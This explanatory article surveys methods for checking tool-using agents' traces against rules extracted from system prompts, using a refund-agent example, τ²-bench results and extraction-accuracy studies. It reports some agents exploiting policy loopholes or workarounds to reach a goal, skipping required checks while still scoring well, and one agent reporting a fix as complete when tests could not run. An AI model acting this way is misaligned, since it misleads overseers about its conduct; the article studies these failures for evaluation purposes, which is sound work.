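# Checking LLM agent behaviour against rules extracted from system prompts: methods, limits and reliability

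## What does it mean for an agent's run to comply with its system prompt?

A tool-using agent is a large language model connected to software it can operate. At each turn, the model either writes a message or requests a tool call, such as an order lookup or a refund. A surrounding program executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then continues. Companies use these agents for customer service, programming and office work.

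Before the user's first message, the developer gives the agent a system prompt, which contains standing instructions on what the agent must and must not do, and a description of each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The trace is the record of the run that follows, with the user's messages, the agent's messages, the tool calls and the tool results in order.

A person can check whether an agent obeyed its prompt by reading the prompt and the trace side by side. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) point out in *Willful Disobedience* that a real deployment can produce thousands of traces a day, far too many to read this way. Their system, AgentPex, is a checker, a system that takes a prompt and a trace and returns verdicts. A checker first turns the prompt into a list of rules, where a rule is one requirement, prohibition or permission narrow enough to get its own verdict. It then decides whether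 the agent followed each rule. Often a second language model, the judge, makes that decision, though an ordinary program can check some rules.

### A refund agent with six rules

Imagine an online shop whose agent handles refunds with four tools: find_customer, get_order, calculate and issue_refund. Its system prompt contains six rules.

1. Verify the customer's identity before changing an order.
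2. Make one tool call at a time, with no text to the customer in the same message.
3. Obtain the customer's explicit confirmation before a refund.
4. Use the calculator for all arithmetic.
5. Make no subjective comments.
6. Be concise unless the customer is upset.

The rules on identity, tool calls, confirmation and subjective comments have near-twins in a real document, the retail policy that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, published with their benchmark. One run of the refund agent goes like this:

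1. A customer writes that two mugs from order 1182 arrived in pieces, that this is the second broken delivery in a month, and that they are furious and want their money back.
2. The agent asks for the email address and postcode on the account.
3. The customer supplies both.
4. The agent calls find_customer, which returns a matching account.
5. The agent calls get_order, which shows the mugs at $18.50 and $24.00, paid by card.
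6. The agent writes that the refund comes to $42.50, explains at some length how the money will reach the card, and asks whether to go ahead.
7. The customer, no calmer, answers yes.
8. In a single message the agent writes that it is issuing the refund now and calls issue_refund for $42.50. The tool returns a success notice and a date of arrival.
9. The agent passes the date on to the customer.

The customer gets the right amount on the right card. Two of the six rules are nonetheless broken.

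| Rule | Verdict | Evidence in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Pass | The lookup at step 4 comes before the refund at step 8 |
| 2. One tool call, no text | Fail | Step 8 combines a message and a tool call |
| 3. Confirmation | Pass | The agent asks at step 6 and the customer agrees at step 7 |
| 4. Calculator | Fail | At step 6 the agent adds two prices without calling calculate |
| 5. No subjective comments | Pass | No message contains an opinion |
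| 6. Concise unless upset | Not applicable | The customer is upset throughout |

For a checker, a run complies with its system prompt when it fails no applicable rule. This run fails at least one, so it does not comply.

A run fails only if the agent breaks a rule. If the agent had called get_order twice, it would have wasted a call but broken no rule. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, makes the same distinction in its instructions for spotting violations. An agent commits a violation if it skips a prerequisite or takes an action that the policy forbids in the current context, but not if it chooses a tool poorly for other reasons. A violation also counts only at the turn where it happens, so if the agent had issued the refund without asking, its message afterwards would not be a second violation.

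A rule is "not applicable" if the situation that triggers it never arose during the run. The refund agent passed three of the five rules that applied, or 60%. A checker that counted "not applicable" as a pass would report four of six, or 67%, and would give a high score to an agent that turned every customer away, because the rules it never triggered would count as passes. *PROBE* (2026), which trains one model to audit another by posing as a customer, reports a real case. The auditor kept asking for a booking for eight passengers, but the target agent never called the booking tool, so there was no booking to check against the passenger limit. The agent did not break the limit, but the run does not show whether it would have done so if it had made a booking.

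### Outcome and procedure

Outcome scoring grades a run only by its end result, such as the final state of the database. The refund run would get a perfect score. Its two failures are procedural violations, which break rules about how the work is done but may leave the end result correct.

An agent can't pass outcome scoring just by claiming success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight booking. The agent may end the conversation by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Outcome scoring can also catch errors that break no rule. Suppose the refund agent had overlooked the second mug and offered $18.50, and the distracted customer had said yes. A checker using the six rules would find no violation, but the run would fail a comparison with the correct database.

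How much a procedural violation matters when the result is right depends on the rule. For the calculator rule, the case that it matters is weak in any single run, since $42.50 is the correct sum. Sharma and colleagues found Claude 3.5 Sonnet doing the same thing, adding $248 and $259 in prose where the rules required a tool. They concede that a developer might see this as a sensible shortcut, but object that developers have no clear way to mark which instructions are binding and which are advice. The identity rule matters more. An agent that never verifies anybody will score perfectly on a test in which every customer is honest, because skipping the check changes the final database only when a customer is an impostor.

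A developer also cannot count on the tools to catch the breach. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) distinguishes tools that enforce the policy themselves from tools that enforce only syntax and existence. A cancellation tool of the first kind checks that the order is still pending and returns an error if it is not, so a forbidden cancellation changes nothing. A tool of the second kind confirms that the reservation exists and cancels it without an error, even if the fare rules forbid it. For rule 3, the refund shop's issue_refund is of the second kind, because it has no access to the conversation and cannot check whether the customer agreed.

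A test can check both the outcome of a run and the agent's conduct. Anthropic sketches an evaluation for a refund request that checks the database for a processed refund, requires an identity check among the tool calls, and has a model grade the agent's empathy. But someone has to write those checks. Im (2026) makes the point more generally in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. Outcome scoring is what software testers call an oracle, a mechanism that decides whether an execution passed, and it works only where someone has prepared the right answer for each task. A deployed service usually has no such answers, but it does have a system prompt, which makes the prompt an attractive source of rules.

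### τ²-bench

Much of the evidence on compliance checking comes from runs of one benchmark, τ²-bench. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, released it in June 2025 as the successor to its 2024 benchmark, τ-bench. A language model plays the customer from a private script that describes who the customer is, what they want and what they will accept. The agent under test gets a policy, a set of tools and a mock database, and the two talk until the customer ends the conversation. In the telecom domain, the simulated customer also has thirty tools for operating a mock phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through steps such as switching off airplane mode or reseating a SIM card.

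| Domain | Tasks | Agent's tools | Basis of the outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 12 | Final database; facts the agent had to tell the customer |
| Retail | 115 | 13 | Final database; for some tasks, statements about the conversation |
| Telecom | 114, sampled from 2,285 | 13 | Tests on the final state, such as whether the phone has service |

The reward is 1 or 0. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) examines what the airline and retail rewards leave out. None of the retail statements covers whether the agent authenticated the customer first or whether the confirmation was valid. The benchmark stores an expected list of tool calls for each task but does not use it in the final reward. The agent does lose its point for some policy breaches, because certain tools reject forbidden operations and because a forbidden change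 can leave the database in the wrong state. For example, outcome scoring detects when an agent cancels a ticket that it should have refused to cancel.

When Barres and colleagues introduced the benchmark, GPT-4.1 solved 74% of retail tasks, 56% of airline tasks and 34% of telecom tasks on a single attempt. Palumbo and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview without added enforcement, and the success rates work out to 63 to 83% on airline tasks and 83 to 88% on retail tasks, depending on the model.

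Every study that reuses these traces inherits two weaknesses. First, the simulated customer makes mistakes. When GPT-4.1 played both customer and agent, human annotators found at least one customer error in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail and 16% of telecom, though only 6 to 13% of conversations contained an error serious enough to make the task fail. Second, some of the answer keys were wrong, so an older run marked as failed may have been misjudged. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the March 2026 successor, corrects faulty expected actions in the original domains.

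On this benchmark, AgentPex flagged at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect reward. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrower and more serious fault, in which a run skips a required policy check but still reaches the correct final state. Im, summarising their airline results, reports that 8 to 17% of database-changing calls had such a hidden violation. The figures differ partly because the studies count different things. AgentPex flags violations of any rule, including the rule against writing text alongside a tool call, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke constantly.

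### What the prompt leaves open

One airline run shows how hard it can be to decide what the policy is. *Soteria* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-mini handling a customer who wanted two reservations cancelled. The agent upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without checking whether any of the flights had already departed. The benchmark gave the run full credit because cancellation was the expected result.

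*Soteria* lists the missing check as one violation and the upgrade as another, an unintended workaround. The missing check clearly breaches the policy, but the upgrade is less clear. In the version of the airline policy that Palumbo and colleagues translated into formal rules, even a basic-economy booking may receive a cabin upgrade, and a business-class booking may be cancelled, so each step seems permitted on its own. Anthropic reports a similar case in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in a τ²-bench booking policy and failed the test as written, though Anthropic considers its solution better for the user. Whether such a workaround is a legitimate solution or an evasion of the policy depends on what the policy's author wanted, which the policy does not state.

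For this reason Sharma and colleagues call prompts partial specifications. A prompt settles only the cases its author thought of, not every case as a full specification would. Microsoft adds, on its project page for AgentPex, that part of the intended behaviour is only implicit in how the agent uses its tools. The refund agent's six rules do not define a verified identity, limit the refund amount, or cover whether the agent may read one customer's address out to another. Any reasonable developer would want to prevent that disclosure, but a checker that works strictly from the prompt has no rule against it and will report no violation.

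In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that language models met requirements missing from the prompt 41.1% of the time. Prompts with such gaps were also twice as likely to get worse results when the model or wording changed. Writing down every requirement did not reliably help, because models follow long lists imperfectly and requirements can conflict. An agent that passes every check has therefore broken none of the rules that somebody wrote and the checker found, but this does not show that it behaved well overall.

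### Measuring a checker

Checkers also make mistakes, and a few standard measures describe them. Suppose a checker flags rules 1 and 2 in the refund run. It is right about rule 2 but wrong about rule 1, perhaps because no tool has "verify" in its name, and it misses the calculator violation under rule 4. Rule 6 did not apply, which leaves five verdicts to score.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
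|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged violations that are real | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Recall | Share of real violations that the checker flags | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of compliant cases that the checker wrongly flags | 1 of 3, or 33% |

Precision also depends on how common violations are. If this checker judged 100 cases of which only 10 were real violations, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would flag 5 of those 10 and 30 of the 90 compliant cases. Its precision would drop to 5 in 35, about 14%.

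Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters after correcting for chance; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The checker and the correct answers agree on three of the five verdicts (rules 2, 3 and 5), an agreement of 0.60. Each flags two of the five rules. If they flagged at random at that rate, both would flag the same rule with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and both would pass it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.52. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which is (0.60 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.17.

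All of these measures require correct answers to compare against, and in practice people supply them. Im had two annotators independently label 120 τ²-bench runs, with separate labels for whether the agent did the task, whether it followed the policy and whether it was right to change the database. Kappa can also measure how far two annotators agree before anyone uses their labels to evaluate a checker.

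Small samples make all of these numbers uncertain. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. The 95% interval for a precision of 1 in 2 runs from about 1% to 99%, while for 50 in 100 it runs from about 40% to 60%.

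## How are checkable rules extracted from a prompt?

The refund agent's system prompt is a numbered list of six short rules, so there is little to extract. Real prompts are longer and messier. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from GitHub and 10 from industrial workflows, and paired them with user requests to make 707 test instructions. These average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, and the longest has 15,630 words. The constraints appear in task descriptions, tool specifications, format notes and worked examples.

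An extractor first gathers all the text that contains instructions and picks out the sentences that direct the agent. It then splits those sentences into single rules and attaches a trigger and any exceptions to each. Finally, it sorts the rules by type and removes duplicates.

### Origins in single prompts

The method behind AgentPex comes from an earlier tool, *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025), for prompts that work like a function in a program, with one input and one output. One example is a prompt that supplies a sentence and a word from it and asks for the word's part-of-speech tag. A language model, GPT-5 in the current version, reads the prompt and writes two lists. The input specification describes valid input. The output rules describe what every output must satisfy, for instance that it contains only the tag.

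An output rule must be concrete and checkable without reference to the other rules. If the prompt contains an example, the extractor must write a rule that also covers other inputs. Output rules must also leave out how the output depends on the input, so that a judge can check an output without seeing the input.

The lists are useful even before testing because they show the developer how a model interprets the prompt. In the tagging example, the extracted input specification requires a single word. The prompt does not specify whether a compound such as "ice cream" is allowed, so the developer can decide and edit the list. PromptPex also writes test inputs for each rule and for its inverse. The inverse of "only the tag" might be "the tag together with its full name", and a test built from it is designed to provoke that mistake. Tests from inverse rules produced more violations than tests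 from ordinary rules on all four models tested (gpt-oss, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 1B).

The approach does not transfer directly to agents. A judge that sees only the refund agent's last message cannot tell whether the customer confirmed the refund, because that rule concerns the order of events in a conversation. PromptPex supports only prompts whose output does not depend on earlier outputs, so it excludes multi-turn conversations. AgentPex also extracts rules from the prompt, but adds rules about sequences of actions and about tools.

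### Finding the instructions

AgentPex first converts a trace into a standard form that contains the system prompt, the tool schema and the message log. The tool schema is a machine-readable list of each tool's arguments and their types. It then extracts the general rules from the prompt and the tool descriptions.

In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma and colleagues print the instructions they give the extracting model. The model must read the system prompt sentence by sentence and collect every explicit directive, including statements about when to refuse a request, using words such as "always", "never", "must" and "should" as cues. It may not add good practices that the prompt does not mention, and it must return an empty list if it finds no rule of the kind it is looking for.

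Qi and colleagues did the opposite on two points. They told GPT-4o to infer any condition the prompt leaves unstated and rewrite the constraint as "if this condition, then this rule". They also had it turn examples into rules, so a prompt whose sample answers are all in JSON yields the rule "respond in JSON" even if the prompt never states it.

A strict extractor misses requirements that any human reader would infer from an example, while a permissive one can invent requirements that the developer never intended. Inference is much less risky in AGENTIF because human annotators checked every constraint. AgentPex runs without that check, but its strict policy should let a developer trace each reported violation to a sentence in the prompt. However, Microsoft describes the tool on its project page as extracting both explicit and implicit rules, which does not match the policy in the paper.

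To handle long prompts, Qi and colleagues divided each instruction into self-contained blocks, such as the task description or the output format, and extracted constraints from one block at a time. They then looked across blocks to complete constraints whose parts were scattered, as often happens with tool specifications.

### One rule, one verdict

AgentPex's instructions call for a separate rule for each item in a directive that covers several. How finely to split directives is a choice, and the totals vary a lot. For the τ²-bench airline domain, AgentPex produced 68 rules about output and 36 about sequences of actions. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) extracted 40 rules from the airline policy, compared with 32 counted by hand. Part of the gap between the two systems arises because EDGEGEN looks only for business rules. But a prompt has no natural number of rules, so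 any score that reports the percentage of rules followed depends on how finely the extractor splits directives.

EDGEGEN is a system from the software company SAP that generates test tasks in which a customer asks for something the policy forbids. To stage such a task, it needs to know the situation in which a rule applies. Its extraction prompt therefore asks for rules of the form "WHEN X situation, agent MUST/MUST NOT do Y". It rejects three sorts of candidate:

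- criteria about the correctness of a result, such as calculating the right refund
- criteria about tool mechanics, such as using the right parameters
- generic criteria, such as "follows policies"

Rules that pair a "when" condition with a required action suit a compliance checker well, because the judge can return "not applicable" if the condition isn't met. For example, one extracted airline rule requires the agent to verify eligibility when a customer requests compensation.

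The extracted rules do not always follow the form. One retail rule requires the agent to deny requests that violate policy, "such as" changing a processed order, exchanging an item for a different type of product, or making several exchange calls on one order. If an agent broke only one of these prohibitions, a single verdict would not show which. The extraction prompt may be part of the cause, because the examples it presents as excellent, including "Agent waits for user response before executing comparison", have no "when" clause either.

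After extraction, EDGEGEN keeps only the five most important rules for building tasks. It combines rules to make harder cases, and five rules already give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A checker that discarded rules this way would miss violations of the discarded rules.

AGENTIF separates the trigger from the requirement by having a model convert each conditional constraint into a yes/no question about the condition and a standalone requirement. For the refund agent's sixth rule, the question would be "Is the customer free of any sign of being upset?" and the requirement would be "Be concise". Qi and colleagues took conditional constraints that o1-mini, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had failed to follow, removed the conditions and ran the models again. More than 30% of the failures disappeared, which suggests that in those cases the model could follow the rule but had not noticed that it applied.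 A judge that has to decide in one step whether a rule applies and whether it was followed could easily make the same mistake.

Some constraints in a prompt govern other constraints. Qi and colleagues call these meta constraints, and about a quarter of AGENTIF's instructions contain them. They select one constraint to follow, add detail to another, or rank several by priority. A flat list of independent rules can't represent a sentence like "if these conflict, the safety rules win", so the extractor has to write it as an exception into every rule it affects. Otherwise, the judge will mark an agent down for setting aside a rule when the prompt told it to.

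### Sorting rules by type

AGENTIF classifies each constraint by what it governs and how the prompt expresses it. The examples below use the refund agent's rules where a suitable one exists.

| Basis | Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it governs | Formatting | Structure or layout of the output | Give dates as year-month-day |
| What it governs | Semantic | Content, completeness or tone | Make no subjective comments |
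| What it governs | Tool | Which tools to use and how to call them | Use the calculator for all arithmetic |
| How it is expressed | Plain | Stated directly and always in force | Make no subjective comments |
| How it is expressed | Conditional | In force only in certain situations | Be concise unless the customer is upset |
| How it is expressed | Example-implied | Shown by a sample, never stated | Every sample reply ends with the order number |

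Qi and colleagues report that about 43% of constraints in real applications are conditional, so an extractor that drops conditions would misstate a large share of the rules.

AgentPex sorts rules into families by the part of the run they constrain. It makes a separate model call, with its own instructions, for each family that needs a model.

| Family | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Output rules | Format, style, refusals, requests for confirmation | System prompt and tool descriptions |
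| Transition rules | Order, combination or mutual exclusion of at least two actions | System prompt and tool descriptions |
| Forbidden tool sequences | Pairs of tools that must not follow one another, each with a reason | System prompt and tool descriptions |
| Argument rules | Required arguments, types and limits for each tool | Tool schema, with no model call |
| Predicted plan | Tool calls that the user's request should need | User's task, system prompt and tools |
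| Predicted final state | What should be true when the task is finished | Plan, starting state, request and conversation |

The extraction instructions differ between rule families in ways that affect the verdicts. For transition rules, the model must quote the exact sentence from the prompt. For output rules, it rewrites the sentence and must phrase any confirmation requirement so that equivalent expressions of consent count. If a prompt demands the literal word "yes", the extracted rule will also accept "go ahead". Most developers probably want this, but the extractor has relaxed the requirement before a judge applies it.

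The output, transition and forbidden-sequence rules do not depend on the customer, so AgentPex can extract them once for each fixed system prompt and reuse them. Sharma and colleagues report that extraction takes an average of five model calls and about 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). They argue that extraction probably needs a top-class model because it means condensing a complex document, while a cheaper model could judge the runs. In their experiments, they used GPT-5 mini for both tasks.

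The rule against inference is hard to enforce. One example in the paper is a forbidden sequence, cancelling a reservation after sending a certificate, with the reason "refund must follow verification". That reason does not mention certificates, so the ban looks like an inference. Another example requires the payment method in a refund call to exist in the customer's profile. AgentPex classifies this as an argument rule but labels it policy-derived, although the paper's appendix states that argument rules come directly from tool schemas.

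### Plans and final states

AgentPex generates the plan and the final state anew for each trace because they depend on what that user wants. In one airline run, a customer suspected that some of her seven reservations were duplicates. The predicted plan was to fetch her profile and all the reservations, cancel two of them, fetch the records again to confirm the change, and total the refund with the calculator. The agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cancelled the right two reservations but did not fetch the records again, and AgentPex reported a deviation from the plan.

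Sharma and colleagues argue that the extra check is justified because a tool call can fail silently or return stale data. The check is sensible, but it comes from a plan that a model proposed, and another competent plan might leave it out. Departing from the plan is therefore weaker evidence of disobedience than breaching a sentence in the prompt, and developers would do well to consider the two kinds of finding separately.

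To prevent invented details, the model predicting the final state may use only names, numbers and identifiers that appear in the starting state, the request or the conversation. It must also treat the plan as authoritative and may not override it by reinterpreting the policy. If the plan wrongly includes a refund, the predicted final state will include it too, and an agent that correctly refuses the refund will appear to have failed twice.

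### Duplicates

Each family has its own model call, so one sentence from the prompt can end up in two families. Sharma and colleagues give the example of an instruction not to write to the user and call a tool in the same message. It restricts a sequence of actions, but a model can also read it as a formatting rule, so an agent that breaks it once may lose points in both families. Merging rules with the same meaning before evaluation would prevent this, but they leave that step to future research.

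### The refund agent's rules

Applied to the six instructions of the refund agent, the procedure gives seven rules. The family in the last column follows AgentPex's definitions.

| Rule | When the agent... | It must or must not... | Exception | Family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | is about to change an order | must already have verified the customer's identity | None | Transition |
| 2a | makes a tool call | must not make another in the same message | None | Transition |
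| 2b | makes a tool call | must not write to the customer in the same message | None | Transition |
| 3 | is about to issue a refund | must already have the customer's explicit confirmation | None | Output |
| 4 | does arithmetic | must use the calculator | None | Output |
| 5 | writes to the customer | must not make subjective comments | None | Output |
| 6 | writes to the customer | must be concise | The customer is upset | Output |

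Rule 3 is an output rule even though it is about order, because AgentPex's instructions exclude confirmation policies from the transition rules and include them among the output rules. The calculator rule does not clearly fit any family. It concerns a tool but does not relate two actions to each other, so it becomes an output rule by elimination. The list of forbidden tool sequences stays empty because no sentence in the prompt bans calling one tool after another tool. The tool schema adds one set of argument requirements for each of the four tools.

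Rule 1 applies before "changing an order", and even this tidy prompt does not define whether a refund counts as a change. If the extractor keeps the original wording, the judge has to decide. The extractor can settle the question by writing "before calling issue_refund", which is probably correct because issue_refund is the only one of the four tools that changes anything.

The score for the run with the broken mugs also depends on how the rules are divided and counted, even though the agent's behaviour is the same. Under the original six rules, the score was three of five, or 60%. Splitting rule 2 raises this to four of six, or 67%, because the agent did make only one call at a time. If each tool's argument requirements also count as one rule and the agent's calls were well formed, the three tools it used add three passes, for seven of nine, or 78%. If rule 2b instead appears in two families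 and the argument rules are left out, the score is four of seven, or 57%.

### Rules that developers write by hand

A developer can skip extraction and write the rules directly. In July 2026 Braintrust, which makes software for evaluating AI systems, and Basis, which builds agents for accountants, released an open format called behavior specs. Wang (2026), in *Supervising agent behavior with behavior specs*, documents the format using the example of a coding agent that should run a project's tests before it reports a task as done. Each spec is a text file named BEHAVIOR.md, with a name and a short description at the top. Every second-level heading below introduces one behaviour, which a judge grades as true, false or NA. NA means that the behaviour does not apply or that the trace has too little evidence to decide.

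The format offers six optional labels: intent, evidence, decision, execution, recovery and failure modes. A developer might use four of them to write the refund agent's confirmation rule like this:

| Label | Text |
|---|---|
| Intent | A refund should rest on the customer's decision about a stated amount. |
| Evidence | Before the refund, the agent has stated the amount and the customer has agreed to it. |
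| Recovery | If the amount changes after the customer agrees, the agent asks again. |
| Failure modes | Refunding without asking; treating a complaint as agreement; refunding a different amount. |

The prompt's sentence, "Obtain the customer's explicit confirmation before a refund", contains none of the detail about amounts, so a strict extractor could not have produced that detail.

The agent never receives these files, so a failed behavior spec shows that the agent did not act as its developer wanted. A failed extracted rule, if the extraction is sound, shows that the agent broke an instruction it had received. In Wang's demonstration, where GPT-4o mini is the default model for both agent and judge, the system prompt's only instructions were to complete the task, report whether it was done and summarise the changes. When the test runner was unavailable, the agent reported its fix as complete,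 and the judge marked both behaviours false. The prompt had no instruction about tests that cannot run, so Wang added one.

The two approaches also differ in which text takes precedence. *Behavior specs, an open standard for supervising long-horizon agents* (Goyal and Troyanovsky, 2026) states that when a specification and the prompt disagree, the specification takes precedence and the team should revise the agent. With extraction, the prompt takes precedence, so any mistake in it carries over into the rules.

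Hand-written files cover much less. Goyal and Troyanovsky estimate that a production agent's prompts and tool descriptions encode hundreds of behaviours, and they consider a complete list unmanageable. They recommend writing specifications only for choices that recur, that a judge can evaluate from a trace, and that matter enough to test continuously. An extractor can easily rebuild the complete list after every edit to the prompt, but a developer then has to sort through a hundred or so rules, many of them minor.

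A developer can also combine the two by extracting a list and then correcting it. PromptPex already lets developers do this for single prompts, by editing the extracted rules and adding constraints from the surrounding software. For the refund agent, the developer could then define what counts as a verified identity and add the missing rule against disclosing another customer's address.

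## How faithful and complete are the extracted rules?

A developer who plans to correct an extracted list needs to know which mistakes to expect and how many. Groundedness, or precision, is the share of extracted rules that are in the prompt. Coverage, or recall, is the share of the prompt's rules that are in the list. Measuring them requires a reference list, which a person usually has to make by reading the prompt and writing down its rules.

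Palumbo and colleagues require the same two properties when a model translates a policy into formal rules, though they call the first one faithfulness. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the text and its translation must allow and forbid the same actions in every state the system can reach. According to the paper, nobody can check this directly because natural language is ambiguous, and existing systems typically leave the translation to an unvalidated model call.

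### Errors on the refund agent's prompt

Suppose an extractor reads the refund agent's six instructions and returns eight rules. Five are correct (rules 1, 2a, 2b, 3 and 5 of the seven-rule version), but the list also has five faults.

| Error | In the extracted list | Effect on the run with the broken mugs |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exception | "Be concise", without "unless the customer is upset" | False alarm at step 6, where the agent explains at length |
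| Invented rule | "Offer a replacement before a refund" | False alarm at step 8 |
| Missed rule | No calculator rule | No report of the real violation at step 6 |
| Duplicate | Rule 2b appears as a transition rule and again as an output rule | Two failures for one message at step 8 |
| Implied rule left out | Nothing requires the refund to match the amount the customer confirmed | None, because both amounts are $42.50 |

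Six of the eight extracted rules (75%) are fully grounded, and the list covers five of the prompt's seven rules (71%). An annotator who accepted "Be concise" as close enough would report 88% and 86%. The duplicate counts as grounded, so repetition raises the grounded percentage. The implied rule affects neither figure because the reference list contains only what the prompt states. An extractor limited to explicit rules, like AgentPex, omits implied rules by design, and this lowers its coverage only if the reference list includes them.

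Even a perfect judge using this list would report four failures in the run, two for the same message and two false alarms, and would not mention the calculator.

### AgentPex's spot check

Sharma and colleagues checked AgentPex's extraction by hand on the telecom domain of τ²-bench, with GPT-5 mini as the extractor. They picked one rule from each of ten randomly chosen extracted lists and looked for it in the system prompt. Nine were fully grounded. The tenth was in the prompt, but the extractor had dropped its condition. They call this a limit on precision rather than a hallucination, which is fair, but a judge would still apply that rule when the condition isn't met.

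To check coverage, they picked ten segments of the prompt and found nine of them in the extracted rules. The missing segment was guidance on JSON formatting, which they say is not a behavioural rule they aim to encode. That exclusion is debatable, since AgentPex's output rules are supposed to include format.

Nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate of roughly 60% to 98%. At those rates, between about two and 42 of AgentPex's 104 output and transition rules for the airline domain would be faulty. The telecom runs also share one system prompt, so the sample provides little evidence of how well extraction would work on a prompt written differently.

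Sharma and colleagues then gave the same items to GPT-4o, a weaker model than the extractor, and GPT-5.2, a stronger one. Both agreed with the human labels 98.3% of the time on groundedness and roughly 90% on coverage. A model that judges ten items once can only score a multiple of 10%, so the 98.3% must come from repeated judgements, but the paper doesn't give the number of repeats. The agreement is some evidence that the human labels were right, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the extractor because it adds no new rules to the sample.

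### Larger measurements

Few larger measurements exist for agent prompts. The closest is an audit by Abichandani and colleagues, who listed the rules in three benchmark policies by hand and compared them with the full set EDGEGEN extracted, before it discarded all but five rules. The third policy comes from ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which the agent manages a phone-like device.

| Policy | Rules listed by hand | Rules extracted | Groundedness | Coverage |
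|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | 32 | 40 | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| τ²-bench retail | 21 | 24 | 100% | 95.2% |
| ToolSandbox | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 63 | 74 | 94.6% | 92.1% |

The percentages correspond to four faulty rules, all from the airline policy, and five missed rules, four of them from the airline policy. That policy has many baggage limits and membership levels, so extraction seems to get worse as policies get more complicated. The samples are small, though, and covering 28 of 32 airline rules is compatible with a true coverage of about 72% to 95%. Abichandani and colleagues do not name the model that extracted the rules.

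One of the faulty rules omits an exception. It forbids baggage beyond the free allowance for the customer's membership and cabin class, although the policy allows extra bags at $50 each. A checker with this rule would fail an agent for selling a bag correctly. EDGEGEN's extraction prompt may contribute to other kinds of errors, because it requires "exactly" a preset number of criteria. If that number is too high for the policy, the model has to split or invent rules, and if it is too low, the model has to omit some.

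There is more evidence for laws and corporate standards. In *Executable Governance for AI*, Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025) extracted rules from parts of the EU AI Act, a risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, the US health privacy rule and Microsoft's standard for responsible AI. Two people independently annotated each passage, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Their system produced at least one rule for 55% of the passages that contained rules in the EU AI Act, 71% in the NIST framework, 76% in the privacy rule and 75% in Microsoft's standard.

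This measure counts a passage as covered even if the rule misstates it. In a separate comparison, Datla and colleagues also scored each rule's content. GPT-5 mini covered 93% of passages and GPT-4o mini 89%, but their conditions scored only 0.44 and 0.30 for similarity to the experts' conditions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Exceptions scored much higher, at 0.91 and 0.87, possibly because many rules have none and two empty fields count as a match. The models usually found the right passage but often misstated when the rule applies. If the same holds for agent prompts, misstated conditions would be a bigger concern for developers than missing rules.

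The amount of text given to the model at once also affects which errors it makes. When Datla and colleagues supplied one sentence at a time, the rules lost qualifiers from neighbouring sentences. Overlapping windows of several sentences produced more duplicates. Whole paragraphs worked best, though the system still dropped qualifiers, mishandled nested exceptions and failed to distinguish clearly between "may", "should" and "shall".

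Duplicates are common, but merging them can reduce coverage. Datla and colleagues extracted 522 rules from the four documents and kept 427 after merging near-identical ones, a reduction of 18%. In the comparison of models, merging lowered GPT-5 mini's coverage from 94% to 89%. One merge they present as correct shows how that can happen. The first rule requires a provider to verify and document that other data would not be enough to detect bias, and the second requires its processing records to explain why. A provider could follow the first rule but break the second by leaving the explanation out of those records.

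Some much larger figures come from automated scoring, which is a weaker test of faithfulness. *SAGE* (Sedigin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-VL-32B to extract 3,896 rules from companies' guideline documents and reports a hallucination rate of 3.2%. The corpus had no expert annotations, and a rule counted as hallucinated only if its text-similarity score with every sentence in the source was below 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match. This test would probably miss a dropped exception, because "Be concise" closely resembles "Be concise unless the customer is upset".

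Mechanical checks are easy to run and can catch many invented and missing rules, but they too can miss a rule that quotes its source accurately but misstates its meaning. The system in *Beyond Similarity* (2026) discards any rule whose quoted source it cannot match to the document, then extracts again from passages containing instructions that no remaining rule quotes. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) describes a check that each of 405 extracted rules corresponds to exactly one annotated statement in the source.

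Human review is better at catching misread rules than missing ones, because a reviewer who reads only the extracted list will have trouble noticing what was left out. AGENTIF's constraints went through human review. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026), one author revised the policy items that a tool had extracted.

Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, test completeness without a full reference list. They extract a specification from a coding session, have a second AI agent rebuild the program from the specification alone, and test the result. A model derives some of the test conditions from the session without using the specification, so an omission can show up as a failed test. The rebuilt programs averaged 5.06 out of 6 across 72 projects. A developer could try something similar with an agent prompt by giving a new agent only the extracted rules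 and seeing where its behaviour departs from the prompt.

### How extraction errors and judging errors combine

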